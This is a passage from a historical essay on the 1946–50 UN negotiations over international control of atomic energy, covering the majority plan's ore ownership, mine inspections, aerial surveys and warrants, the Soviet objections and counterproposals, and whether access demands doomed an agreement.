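| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic inspection, unless the reactors in one area together hold or make enough nuclear fuel to matter militarily |
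| Other reactors | Licensing, inspection, supervision or agency management, depending on size and design |
| Plants that extract plutonium from reactor fuel, except at small research reactors | Agency management |
| Plants that separate uranium-235 | Agency management |

The difference lies partly in the quality of the accounts. To check whether material has gone missing, an accountant compares what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains inside. The delegates found that this method was not yet reliable for uranium-235 in a separation plant or plutonium in a reactor. They added that even much better accounts would not be enough there, because the product was so close to a weapon.

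The delegates agreed with the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants that peaceful and military production are identical until a very late stage. But they also asked how well an outsider could account for the material and how soon a thief could use it, and on both points a mine is the easiest place to inspect. Their argument was better than the consultants' for mines that a state has declared, but it does not address undeclared mines.

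### The Second Report: the agency owns the ore once it leaves the ground

The Security Council returned the subject to the commission in March 1947, and the delegates began to turn their findings into specific proposals. Belgium, whose colony held the richest known uranium ore, had gained a seat on the commission by joining the Security Council in January, shortly before the drafting of rules for ore began.

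The commission adopted its Second Report on 10 and 11 September. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France and the United States among the governments in favour. The Soviet Union rejected the report and Poland abstained.

Under the Second Report, the international agency would own source material as soon as it was removed from the ground. Deposits and mines could stay in national or private hands, and states or companies could go on mining under a licence from the agency. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists licences, guards, inspections, and prohibitions on states and individuals under the heading of mines, and it refers to penalties that the agency could apply itself. States would have to report their deposits, mines, mills and waste dumps, and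 the agency would verify the reports. The index also has an entry for compensating mine owners for their losses, which the plan would not have needed if the agency were to own every mine.

Under the Second Report, the agency would own ore once it was dug, so a government that held back ten tonnes of concentrate would be holding the agency's property. Under inspection alone, the concentrate would belong to the government, which could argue about faulty scales or late paperwork. Ownership would also let the agency decide where the ore went next, how much of it to store, and how much to release for national research. States would keep less control than general finding 2 might suggest, because a government could own a uranium mine but could not keep the uranium or choose a foreign buyer for it.

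The change also weakened the consultants' "red light", because a uranium mine in national hands was no longer a violation in itself. An observer would now have to check the agency's list to see whether the mine had a licence. That would take a minute, so the loss was small, provided that the observer could recognise a uranium mine.

By-products complicated ownership. Colorado ore contained vanadium, and some gold-bearing rock contained uranium, so a rule giving the agency everything in the ore would have included vanadium and gold that belonged to others. The UN Atomic Energy Commission created a separate term for the "other important constituents" of source material and discussed by-product mines as a distinct case.

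The delegates then had to decide how much each country could mine, a question the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had left to the negotiators. They settled on quotas for both mining and nuclear fuel production. The treaty would set the principles for these quotas, and the agency would apply them. Quotas had a security purpose, because stockpiled uranium not yet needed for peaceful work could be seized. They also affected each country's income and reserves. An agency free to set output each year could have depleted any member's deposits, as the Anglo-American Trust meant to deplete the Congo's, so a state that expected to lose votes in the agency would want the principles in the treaty.

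No principle was easy to apply. If the agency bought the cheapest ore first, it would close most poor mines, including nearly every mine in Soviet Central Asia. If it set quotas in proportion to reserves, it would need to know their size, and the First Report had already found that sampling was inaccurate in most mines. A government could exaggerate its deposits to win a bigger quota, or hide some of them to keep ore for later. Either way the agency would need its own geologists on the ground, so the majority still needed surveys even after giving up ownership of the mines.

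### What the agency would look for

The First Report has a long chapter on finding clandestine activities, and it works backwards from the bomb. A workshop that assembles bombs is small and has no features that give it away, so the delegates thought it almost impossible to find. A secret refinery could pass for an ordinary chemical works. The agency therefore had to concentrate on the steps that leave large traces, and stop a state from accumulating nuclear fuel in the first place. The UN Atomic Energy Commission listed six signs:

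- mining on a substantial scale
- large or unusual buildings for separation plants, reactors and chemical extraction
- very heavy use of electricity at separation plants
- large supplies of fresh water for cooling some reactors, which would put them beside rivers or lakes
- radioactive waste from reactors and extraction plants
- thick shielding against radiation at the same two kinds of plant

The delegates saw no technical reason to expect these plants to shrink enough over the next few years to become inconspicuous. A state might split an operation into smaller parts, but then it would have more sites to hide. This judgement was sound for the 1940s but no longer held once engineers built gas centrifuges that could enrich uranium in modest buildings with far less electricity. The delegates had heard of gas centrifuges and put them on the list of equipment that states should report.

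That list was part of a system of regular reports. States would have to tell the agency about geological formations that might contain uranium or thorium, and about any mine big enough to be a source of either. They would also report the manufacture, shipment, location and use of specialised goods such as diffusion barriers, heavy water and large amounts of very pure graphite. The delegates considered reports on large construction projects and on large producers or users of heat and electricity desirable but not essential. Such reports would have given the agency a fair outline of the economy of most industrial countries.

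Governments could leave things out of their reports, so the agency needed a way to check them. The UN Atomic Energy Commission considered four rights essential: to travel freely, to enter and inspect, to survey from the air and to survey on the ground. Its recommendations added that inspectors must be able to enter, leave and move about every member's territory "unhindered by national or local authorities", and that no government could use a veto to obstruct them.

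The delegates thought it impracticable and undesirable to inspect all of a nation's industry routinely. For most places, the agency would need demonstrable grounds for suspicion and would inspect only as far as necessary to settle reasonable doubts. It would follow legal procedures, which must not delay legitimate access. But the existence of three kinds of site would itself be grounds for suspicion: any mine in an area known or likely to contain significant uranium or thorium, any plant that processed concentrates with even a small proportion of either, and certain types of industrial installation that the treaty would name.

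The agency would also have to visit all mines outside those areas from time to time to check that they were not producing uranium as a by-product. The only exceptions were mines in rock where the geology ruled out uranium and thorium. The commission meant this rule to solve the by-product problem in the original plan, but poor uranium ore is so widespread that the rule could have required inspections across a large part of the world's mining industry.

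The delegates argued that strict control of mining would reduce the need for inspections elsewhere. If the agency could be confident that no uranium was missing and that nobody was mining in secret, it would have much less reason to search ordinary factories, where the delegates expected interference to be "most irksome". This bargain was reasonable for a country with busy private factories and little to hide in its mining districts, but worse for one that used prisoners to mine uranium and kept the mines' locations secret.

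### Aircraft and ground parties

The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use aircraft because they could survey large areas quickly and cheaply, and because photographs provide a permanent record. By comparing photographs taken at different times, an analyst can easily spot new buildings and big alterations. The delegates thought camouflage might disguise a building's purpose but would not hide the building. In areas with known or likely ore, the agency would in some cases have a permanent right to make periodic flights. Elsewhere it would have to show grounds for suspicion. The Soviet delegate on the drafting group, Professor Alexandrov, declined to discuss these passages, saying they had more to do with economic matters than with secret mining.

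According to the chapter, photographs can show that a mine exists but not what it produces. An analyst can learn a good deal from them about how much power and water a factory uses, but cannot be sure what it makes. Heavy industry in the background makes the pictures harder to interpret, and they cannot reveal what is hidden by forests, in caves or underground.

Ground parties would cover the rest by looking for mines and large buildings, mapping the geology, testing samples for radioactivity, and using seismic instruments to detect mine blasting. The delegates preferred ground parties to aircraft in built-up districts because they thought people on the ground would usually pick up less irrelevant information than a camera that records everything under its flight path. They also suggested inspecting vehicles and cargoes entering or leaving a uranium district, since a remote mine needs supplies,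 but admitted that this would help less where the goods travelled by boat or seaplane.

Because no single source of information was enough, the agency's staff would have to combine reports, geology, photographs, ground surveys and what they had learned at declared sites to decide where to send inspectors.

The delegates considered it "inevitable" that any adequate system would lead inspectors to see and learn about activities unrelated to atomic energy. They proposed special restraints on the misuse or disclosure of such information, and assumed that the agency's staff would be loyal and discreet. They also acknowledged that the agency's needs would conflict with national sovereignty and existing custom, and left that conflict to the people who would later define its powers. A promise of discretion would do little to reassure a government that feared the inspectors themselves, because an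 air force planner could use a photograph of a railway junction without publishing it.

### Warrants, consent and military land

The commission spent much of 1947 on those limits. The UN's *Rights of and limitations on the international agency* (1947), a 17-page working paper dated 23 July, covered inspections, surveys and explorations. The Second Report, in September, contained a full set of rules.

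The UN Atomic Energy Commission's rules provided separately for routine aerial surveys of areas known to contain source material, spot surveys, and surveys on suspicion of clandestine activity. Since spot surveys were a separate category from surveys on suspicion, the agency evidently did not need a suspicion to make one. If the agency flew only over known ore and places it already suspected, a government could hide a reactor somewhere else, as long as it didn't arouse suspicion. The possibility of an unexpected flight meant that a government couldn't be sure any site was safe. Ground surveys and explorations for source material had their own rules.

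Much of the code concerned how inspectors should behave. The agency would notify the national authorities of a survey, and liaison representatives would deal with the survey party. Inspectors would travel on United Nations papers, and the code provided for their visas, transport and legal immunity. The agency would pay for any damage they did. It could also open a formal inquiry.

The most delicate rules covered private and restricted places, such as a walled factory or a zone that the government had closed. Inspectors who suspected secret work in one of them could enter lawfully with either special consent from the state or a warrant. The Second Report called for courts, other bodies or officials to issue the warrants, and the delegates also discussed a role for the International Court of Justice. The index lists military reservations as "not exempt" under its general heading for inspections,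 surveys and explorations.

Warrants came from the domestic law of countries such as the United States, where a judge decides whether the police have good enough reason to enter a house. A warrant protects the owner from searches made without good reason, and it lets inspectors enter when the owner refuses. Both functions depend on a judge who can decide against the government. In the Soviet Union of 1947, no court would have done so in a matter of state security, so a Soviet court would presumably have issued a warrant only if Stalin wanted it to. That may be why the delegates considered the International Court, which a government could not instruct. But the Court had no police, and Soviet guards would not have admitted inspectors on the strength of its warrant alone.

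The delegates refused to exempt military land, which was probably the exemption that mattered most. With it, a state could have hidden a reactor by declaring the site a military base. Any exemption broad enough to reassure a general staff would also have let a state hide a bomb programme. So the majority asked for access to everything in principle and relied on procedure to limit the number and scope of visits.

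### A suspected mine, from photograph to entry

A hypothetical case shows how the rules of the two reports would have worked together. A state that has joined the treaty has closed a mountain district to foreigners and declared no mine there. It is secretly digging about 20 tonnes a day of ore containing 0.2 per cent uranium, which yields enough uranium for one bomb a year, according to the estimate in the previous section.

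The agency's geologists first consider the district's geology. The state has had to report formations that might contain uranium, and whether or not it reported this district, older scientific papers describe radioactive minerals there. That makes the district an area with likely ore, so the agency adds it to its schedule of routine flights and notifies the national authorities that an aircraft is coming.

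The first photographs show a valley with a track and a few huts. Photographs taken a year later show a wider road, new roofs and a pale heap beside a stream. At an ore grade of 0.2 per cent, nearly all of the 7,200 tonnes dug that year ends up as waste. If broken rock weighs about 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, the heap has a volume of 4,500 cubic metres, enough to cover a square 30 metres on each side to a depth of 5 metres. An analyst comparing the two sets should see the heap. Very rich ore would leave almost nothing to photograph, so the method works best on poor ore, which is what the Soviet Union was mining.

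The analyst still doesn't know whether the mine produces uranium or something else, such as lead. The staff check the state's reports and find no mine listed at that place. They also check the agency's information on power lines and traffic in the district. In other districts they might need such evidence to justify an inspection, but the First Report treats any mine in an area with likely uranium as sufficient reason for one.

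The agency asks to send a ground party. If the government agrees, a liaison officer meets the inspectors, who sample the stream and the waste heap on their way to the mine. If the government refuses because the valley is a military reservation, the refusal has no legal force, since the Second Report does not exempt military land. Because the site is restricted, the agency then asks for special consent. If the government withholds it, the agency applies for a warrant and submits the two sets of photographs, the geological papers and the gap in the state's reports.

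A slow application matters less for a mine than for most other sites. The operators can stop work, send the workers away and remove the concentrate, but they cannot fill in the tunnels or move the heap in a few weeks, and the heap stays radioactive. A laboratory or a bomb workshop could be empty by the time the inspectors arrived. This was another reason to put so much effort into the first stage of production.

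With a warrant, the inspectors enter and sample the ore and the product. If the mine produces lead, they leave, the agency pays for any damage, and its staff must not disclose what they saw of the road, the garrison and the workforce. If they find uranium, the state has broken the treaty. The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the agency to report any serious violation at once to the other parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

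If the state blocks the inspectors at the gate, the agency and other governments do not learn what is in the valley, but they do learn that a member has refused a lawful inspection of an undeclared mine in a uranium region. The majority plan made such a refusal a violation in itself. A government hiding something unrelated to atomic energy, such as a prison camp, would have had to choose between exposing it and looking guilty of making bombs.

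### The Third Report

The commission never tested any of this. The delegates discussed the Soviet alternative during the winter of 1947–48 but made no progress towards agreement. On 7 May 1948 the French delegation presented a summary of the majority plan, which became part of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Third report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), dated 17 May. By then the plan had detailed rules for a survey flight over a uranium district, but no agreed scheme for the agency's organisation and finances or for the stages by which control would come into force. According to Wu, the negotiators admitted in the report that they had reached a stalemate.

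## The Soviet objections and counterproposals, June 1946 to 1950

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, by proposing a treaty banning atomic weapons. His draft did not mention mines, surveys or inspectors. Over the next three years, Soviet diplomats accepted inspection in principle and described in some detail the kind they would allow. They never accepted international ownership of ore or a general right to search for it.

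### The draft convention of June 1946

Gromyko went over the draft again in a speech of 16 June 1948, printed in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Every state that signed would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all its bombs, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Under the draft, any breach would be a most serious international crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko also proposed a committee whose tasks would include working out sanctions.

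In 1946 only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The penalties depended on national courts, and no Soviet court would have convicted an official for building a bomb on Stalin's orders. The Belgian delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, told the Security Council that a treaty containing only a ban would be a vain gesture, and possibly a dangerous one.

Earlier in the same meeting, Gromyko had responded to the general complaint that some states would break a ban. He said the same was true of any treaty, yet governments still signed treaties. This answer was not quite adequate, because a government that catches a partner cheating on a trade agreement can retaliate later, but one that learns of a secret stock of bombs may learn of it too late. He argued more convincingly that states had to decide what they were forbidding before they could sensibly design controls to enforce it. He also said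 the Americans were using the details of control to put off the ban. The Assembly's resolution of January 1946 had asked for both the elimination of atomic weapons and effective safeguards, so each side could quote the part that supported its position.

### Alexandrov's note on surveys

The first recorded Soviet objection to the surveys appears in a footnote to the United Nations First Report. Professor Alexandrov refused to discuss them on the grounds that they had more to do with economic and other matters than with secret mining.

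Alexandrov complained that surveys would reveal too much besides mines, though he did not claim that they would miss the mines. The First Report partly supports his complaint, since it predicted that photographs would show the flow of a plant's raw materials and products as well as its use of power and water. An agency that photographed a steelworks to check that it was not a separation plant would also learn roughly how much steel it made.

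The majority answered with its rule confining routine flights to areas with known or likely ore. The rule formally limited the flights, but it protected a government with a huge and poorly explored territory less, because geologists could call much of that territory "likely". But Alexandrov's refusal also lost the Soviet side the chance to bargain over narrower flight zones or over who would keep the photographs, and the other delegates wrote the rules without him.

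### Sovereignty, the Charter and the veto

By March 1947, when the Security Council debated the First Report, Soviet diplomats were making several objections in the name of sovereignty. The legal one rested on the United Nations Charter, which is based on the sovereign equality of its members and says that the organisation may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Mining and power generation had always been such matters. Under the majority plan, an outside body would own mined ore and could, with a warrant, enter even military land. Andrei Vyshinsky, the former prosecutor of the Moscow show trials who led the Soviet delegation at the General Assembly in 1948, called the plan "a clear formulation designed to deny the sovereignty of States".

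The plan was legal, since states give up some freedom in every treaty they sign. The strongest form of the objection is that only the state concerned can decide to give up so much, and that it does other states no wrong by refusing. Gromyko came close to saying this in 1948, when he said that other governments might be willing to put branches of their economies under foreign control, and that this was their affair.

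Western and allied delegates acknowledged that the plan limited sovereignty. Tsiang, the Chinese delegate, called the limits a timid step compared with the world government that many scientists wanted, and stressed that they would bind every country equally. Van Langenhove, the Belgian delegate, argued that the size of the restrictions mattered less than whether states could have any real security without them. Belgium had more to lose than most countries because its colony had the world's richest uranium, yet he openly described the plan as a kind of "international socialization" of atomic energy.

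India, which had large thorium deposits, also objected to international ownership, though it had no dispute with the United States over the bomb. At the 1948 Assembly its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, said that India could not accept international ownership of uranium and thorium while oil remained privately owned and under no international control. She thought that free inspection and control of production would be enough. Her objection shows that a government could oppose common ownership of ore without opposing inspection.

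The other legal objection was that the majority plan bypassed the veto. Under the Charter, the Security Council decides on sanctions, and each permanent member can block them. Gromyko argued that the plan would let the control agency punish states by simple majority, which in practice meant on American instructions. He suggested that the agency lacked only a retired American general to run it. The great powers had joined the United Nations on the condition that they would have a veto, and without it the Soviet government would have faced sanctions voted by its rivals.

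The First Report had already replied for the majority that a state that signed the treaty freely should not be able to use a veto to escape the consequences of breaking it. The two sides were closer on the agency's daily work than their speeches suggest. Juliusz Katz-Suchy, the Polish delegate, said in the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948) that the unanimity rule applied only in the Security Council and must not apply in any other UN body. The dispute was therefore about punishment. The veto probably mattered less there than either side claimed, because no UN vote could have made the United States or the Soviet Union accept serious sanctions without a war.

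### A foreign majority and Soviet industry

The economic objection was about who would control the agency. In the 1940s many people expected atomic power to become a major source of energy, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding a ruined economy. Under the majority plan, the agency would run or license Soviet atomic plants and apply the quotas. Gromyko said in a March 1947 speech that the Soviet Union expected a majority in the agency whose goodwill it could not count on, and that it would not let that majority control its economy. Vyshinsky later warned that the agency "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries".

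The voting record supports the prediction. When the twelve-member commission voted on the Second Report, the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland also declined to join the majority. In November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6. In an agency with a similar membership, the Soviet Union would have lost almost every contested vote, including those on where to build reactors and which mines to keep open. Katz-Suchy also thought the agency's staff would not be neutral. Baruch had wanted to recruit on proven competence and only "so far as possible" on an international basis, which Katz-Suchy expected to mean hiring Americans.

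Hector McNeil, a British Foreign Office minister, answered for the majority. He said that Vyshinsky was prejudging the result, because the commission had not yet settled how the agency would be composed or directed. He said that Britain would not let any one country run the agency, which would own material on behalf of the whole United Nations, under strict limits that the commission still had to define. He also complained that Vyshinsky had not explained how the Americans would get control of the agency's decisions.

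This reply was partly weak, because McNeil was asking the Soviet Union to trust an agency when nobody could yet say who would run it. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada gave a better answer in the same debate, although he was replying to an Indian amendment. According to the UN General Assembly's record, he cited a Security Council resolution of 10 March 1947, under which a government's agreement to any part of the plan was preliminary until it had accepted the whole. The Soviet Union could therefore have negotiated over seats, votes and staff indefinitely and still refused to sign. McNaughton also said that Canada, which had large uranium deposits, expected to gain from international development, but Canada could reasonably expect to be on the winning side of most votes.

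### The target map

Of Vyshinsky's objections, the strategic one concerned surveys most directly. He said the plan would require the Soviet Union to reveal where its heavy industry and arms factories were, giving United Nations inspectors "a complete map of military objectives". He assumed the American general staff would soon obtain a copy of it.

He took much of the argument from Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had published a book on the military and political consequences of atomic energy that year. McNeil read passages from it to the Assembly. Blackett began with the fact that the United States had atomic bombs and openly treated them as a normal means of war. A country with a small number of very powerful bombs needs to know exactly where to drop them. The Soviet government kept the locations of its factories and even whole new industrial areas secret, and Blackett thought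 its commanders were right to regard this secrecy as a considerable military asset, which international inspectors and survey aircraft would inevitably destroy. The Americans would suffer no comparable loss if Soviet officers obtained a map of American targets, because most of those places were already public knowledge.

The argument applies even if the inspectors are honest, because they would still have to send their photographs and reports to a headquarters, where any government with a sympathizer on the staff might see them. The Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, put it more crudely, saying that control over mining, transport and processing would turn the agency into a vast centre of international espionage. Yugoslavia still sided with Moscow on this question in November 1948, although Stalin had broken with it five months earlier.

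McNeil called the argument the most surprising he had heard at a conference on international cooperation. According to the UN General Assembly, he said that anyone could photograph American military installations and that Soviet diplomats could travel freely in the United States. He argued that the United Nations would reward secrecy if it accepted Blackett's reasoning. A speaker made the same argument a year later in the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), saying that American maps, apparently unlike Soviet ones, were accurate, and that the United States did not want to hide its towns.

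Blackett's premise is conceded in these replies. If American towns and factories were already on public maps, surveys would remove almost no secrecy from the United States and a great deal from the Soviet Union. McNeil argued that it was unfair to expect others to give up effective inspection to protect the Soviet government's choice to keep its country closed, while Blackett was concerned with the military effect. Both can be right, and the majority offered the Soviet Union nothing to make up for what it would lose.

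McNeil also cited Katz-Suchy's estimate that the aerial photography would take about two years, and suggested that such a slow survey was nothing to worry about. But the finished survey would still provide a map of targets, and Katz-Suchy had given the figure to support a different complaint.

### Ore first, bombs later

That complaint was about timing. The majority plan would introduce control in stages, starting with mines and raw materials. Gromyko objected to this order, asking, "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" The delegates had not agreed when control would reach the American plants that made nuclear fuel, or when the United States would give up its bombs.

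In February 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed an amendment to the First Report under which inspection of every existing nuclear fuel plant would begin as soon as the treaty came into force. Other delegations asked that states set up the agency before inspections began, and that inspection of ore sources start at the same time as inspection of plants. By Gromyko's account in the UN Security Council record, his delegation accepted both changes, but the Americans still objected that stages were a separate subject for later. None of the commission's three reports set any time limits. Gromyko also said that most of the commission had at first agreed to a clause on destroying existing bombs and using their nuclear fuel peacefully, but had then dropped it under American pressure.

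Katz-Suchy claimed that all the stages together would take at least thirty years. He gave no calculation, and the majority had never published a timetable, so the number was probably a guess. The two years he gave for the first stage would have been enough to worry a Soviet planner. The American stockpile, whose size was secret, grew from about 50 bombs in 1948 to about 300 in 1950.

McNaughton said that control had to begin with the ore. Making nuclear fuel is slow, complicated and expensive, he explained, but turning it into bombs is fairly quick, so a treaty that controlled only the last step would give too little warning. This is a good reason for including mines, but not for leaving American plants until later. Tsiang said that the United States would be making the greatest sacrifice because it was so far ahead, and that it was entitled to be sure nobody else was making bombs before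 it gave up its own. That is a reason for keeping some bombs until the surveys were complete, but it hardly explains why inspectors could not visit Oak Ridge in the meantime.

McNeil admitted that the commission had not discussed the later stages. He said Britain would probably also reject a final plan that did not share burdens and benefits equally. Of the four objections, the one about timing seems the best founded, because the majority could have answered it with a timetable but did not produce one in two years.

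The Soviet Union had previously wanted a ban on atomic weapons before controls. In the autumn of 1948 it proposed that states sign two treaties together, one banning the weapons and one setting up controls, and bring both into force on the same day. This was a real concession, but inspectors would have needed months or years to find out whether anyone was cheating, and the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before they finished.

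### The proposals of 11 June 1947

The fullest Soviet alternative dates from 11 June 1947. Gromyko's summary in the UN Security Council record describes an international control commission that would periodically inspect mines and the plants that produced atomic materials or energy. It would also carry out special investigations whenever there was reason to suspect a breach of the ban.

Inspectors would have fairly broad powers at declared sites. They could enter any mine, plant or store, check stocks of ore, nuclear fuel and half-finished products, and study production, but only as far as needed to control how the material was used. They could also ask any government for data and reports on its atomic industry and check what it sent. States would still own and manage everything, and could build new plants without permission.

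| | Majority plan | Soviet proposals of June 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of mines | National or private, under an agency licence | National, with no licence |
| Ownership of ore once dug | Agency | State |
| Plants making nuclear fuel | Agency runs the most dangerous | State owns and runs all of them |
| Declared mines | Inspection with full access, guards and independent measurement | Periodic inspection with access to the site, its stocks and its operations |
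| Undeclared sites | Aerial and ground surveys, spot surveys, entry by consent or warrant | Special investigation when there is reason to suspect a breach |
| Penalties | Agency may apply some itself, with no veto | Security Council only, with the veto |
| Start of control | In stages, with no agreed dates | All mines and plants at once |

The gap was narrowest at declared mines, where the First Report had considered inspection adequate. It was much wider at plants. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so the first Soviet production reactor, with a planned power of 100 megawatts, would make about 100 grams a day at full power. A bomb of the Nagasaki type used about 6 kilograms, which such a reactor could produce in about 60 days. If inspectors came every six months, a state could remove three bombs' worth of plutonium between visits. It could also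 keep the plutonium openly and lawfully, then expel the inspectors on the day it decided to make weapons. A state could seize a plant under the majority plan too, but it would have to take the plant from the agency's staff.

The other wide gap was over undeclared sites. In the earlier example of the closed mountain valley, the Soviet proposals would allow no aerial photography, so nobody would see the waste heap grow. Inspectors would find the accounts at declared mines in order, because the hidden mine's ore would not be recorded in them. The control commission could order a special investigation if it had reason to suspect the valley, but that reason would have to come from a defector, a foreign intelligence service or a careless official.

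The majority made this criticism in the spring of 1948, when the commission's working committee resolved that the Soviet proposals would not ensure effective control. Gromyko answered that an investigation without grounds would be "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State". He was right that investigators need grounds, and the majority plan also required them in most places. The two sides disagreed about how the agency would obtain them. The majority wanted it to find grounds for suspicion through surveys, and the Soviet proposals provided no comparable method.

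In 1947 the British delegation asked the Soviet side precise questions about how far its proposed inspection would go. McNeil told the Assembly in 1948 that the Soviet side had shown no willingness in any of its answers to accept a comprehensive system. Gromyko said that no delegation, including the American one, had objected to the substance of the June proposals, and that the Americans complained only about what was missing. His account is compatible with McNeil's, since the Western case against the proposals was largely about what they left out.

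### Quotas and the six-power talks

At the 1948 Assembly, Vyshinsky suggested quotas as an alternative to international ownership. A treaty could fix each country's fair share of raw materials and nuclear fuel, and he said that settling these quotas "would permit us to escape from the deadlock". The majority plan also had quotas, but under it an international agency would own the material and could withhold it. In Vyshinsky's version, states would keep their ore and plants and limit their own output.

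Quotas fixed by treaty would have met much of the economic objection, because a foreign majority could not have reduced a country's share. They would have done little for verification, because inspectors would still have needed to know how much each country mined, including at undeclared mines. McNeil called quotas a difficult question but offered to put them on the agenda of new talks, along with national sovereignty.

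The Assembly assigned those talks to the six governments that had sponsored its original resolution: Britain, Canada, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. They met in 1949 but did not agree. That October, all except the Soviet Union published a joint statement on the consultations. The five governments said they put world security first and would accept changes to traditional ideas of sovereignty where security required them, while the Soviet Union put its sovereignty first.

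This described the Soviet legal objection fairly but left out the strategic one. The Soviet government feared atomic attack, and it refused to reveal the location of its factories partly for security. The five could have answered that the Soviet Union would be safer in a world without atomic bombs, even if the location of its factories were known. But that answer depended on the United States giving up its bombs, and the majority still had no date for that.

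The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 weakened the complaint about timing, since Soviet plants and bombs would now also be outside control during the early stages. Vyshinsky began his speech at the UN General Assembly's *253rd plenary meeting* that November by returning to the resolution of January 1946. The Assembly adopted a resolution asking the six governments to continue their talks. The talks ended in January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out because the Nationalist government still held China's seat.

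## Did the access demands sink the agreement?

On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the majority plan. Nine members voted for the resolution, and only the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. Philip Jessup, the deputy American representative, had explained the Soviet position when he opened the debate on 11 June. According to a summary in a note to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), he said Moscow objected because it thought the plan infringed its sovereignty, not because it thought the plan would not work.

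A stronger version of this explanation, now common, is that the Soviet Union would have signed some agreement if nobody had asked it to open its territory to surveyors and give up its ore. That is true only if Stalin refused the majority plan because of those demands and would have signed a treaty without them. There is good evidence that the demands alone would have made him refuse, but much less evidence that he would have signed without them. The United States would also have had to sign any treaty.

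### What Soviet secrecy protected

Blackett's argument about the target map depended on the American monopoly of the bomb, and the growth of the American stockpile makes it look stronger. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the 1940s talks for lessons about new technologies such as AI, puts that stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. If the aerial survey had begun in 1947 and taken the two years that Katz-Suchy expected, the agency would have finished its photographs just as the United States acquired enough bombs to make full use of them. The Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949, so it had no comparable use for a map of American cities.

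The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes at length, thought the Soviet government had more to fear from showing how weak it was. If American officials learned how much of the country lay in ruins, they might reconsider their own policy. The Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of the country's condition as one of its greatest foreign policy assets. Between 1946 and 1954 hardly any foreigners except diplomats and Communists could enter, and the restrictions were tighter than during the purges of the 1930s. Ulam did not think embarrassment about the police state could explain this, because by 1947 few people in the West still had illusions about it.

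The demand for uranium surveys was especially hard for the Soviets to accept, because surveyors in Central Asia would have seen how little uranium Stalin had. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, wrote in a passage quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He objected that the Americans were asking it to reveal both before they decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have taken the results and abandoned the plan, losing little.

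Each of these reasons was strong enough on its own for Stalin to refuse surveyors. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing the historian Gregg Herken, add that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in general, whether for inspection or monitoring.

### What American officials expected

Some Americans foresaw the Soviet refusal before Baruch had presented anything. On 5 April 1946, eight days after the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Oppenheimer, the plan's main scientific author, discussed it at Baruch's home. *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. John M. Hancock* (Hancock, 1946), written by one of Baruch's chief advisers, records Oppenheimer's view that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer therefore expected the plan to require a change in how the Soviet Union was run. He still wanted to make an honourable proposal, to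 find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate.

Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, was gloomier. In a telegram of 28 April, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith 1946), he predicted that the Russians would hold out for full technical data on making atomic explosives and for freedom to use it without "any form of observation, supervision or control". He did not entirely rule out a more moderate settlement, but could not think what would push them into one. He thought Soviet leaders knew that the American political system would not let Washington use its temporary lead as a threat, and that they were probably confident of getting their own bomb if they waited. The telegram is good evidence that Americans expected Moscow to refuse supervision, but Smith attributed the refusal mainly to the bomb that Moscow expected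 to build, and did not mention factories, camps or targets.

Smith (1946) called inspection "the basic issue" in a second telegram to the Secretary of State, received on 26 June, and accused Gromyko of obscuring it. Llewellyn Thompson, who headed the State Department's division for Eastern Europe, agreed, but the department's United Nations specialists thought inspection was probably not the basic issue at that point. Doyle (1946) passed their opinion on to Acheson in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*.

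The bluntest Soviet statement came that October in a private conversation between Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat, and Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Sobolev said that his government was not interested in the Baruch proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept any form of international inspection, even if the United States stopped making bombs. If he was right, fear of American bombing was not the main reason for keeping inspectors out. Sobolev's objection also went beyond access to Soviet territory, since a government that wanted no outside control would have rejected a treaty that let inspectors visit even a few places.

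Lindsay's colleagues had still not quite given up on 8 November, when they discussed with Acheson how to write the commission's report. Lindsay (1946), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. Franklin A. Lindsay*, records the idea of setting out each side's position separately, so that the Soviet delegation would not have to reject the American plan publicly and could change its mind later.

### Stalin's decision to build a bomb

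In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, seven months before the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed surveys. The proposal therefore cannot have caused his decision, but it might have kept him from reversing it. Governments sometimes start weapons programmes and later trade them away, so the early date is weak evidence about what Stalin would have accepted in 1947.

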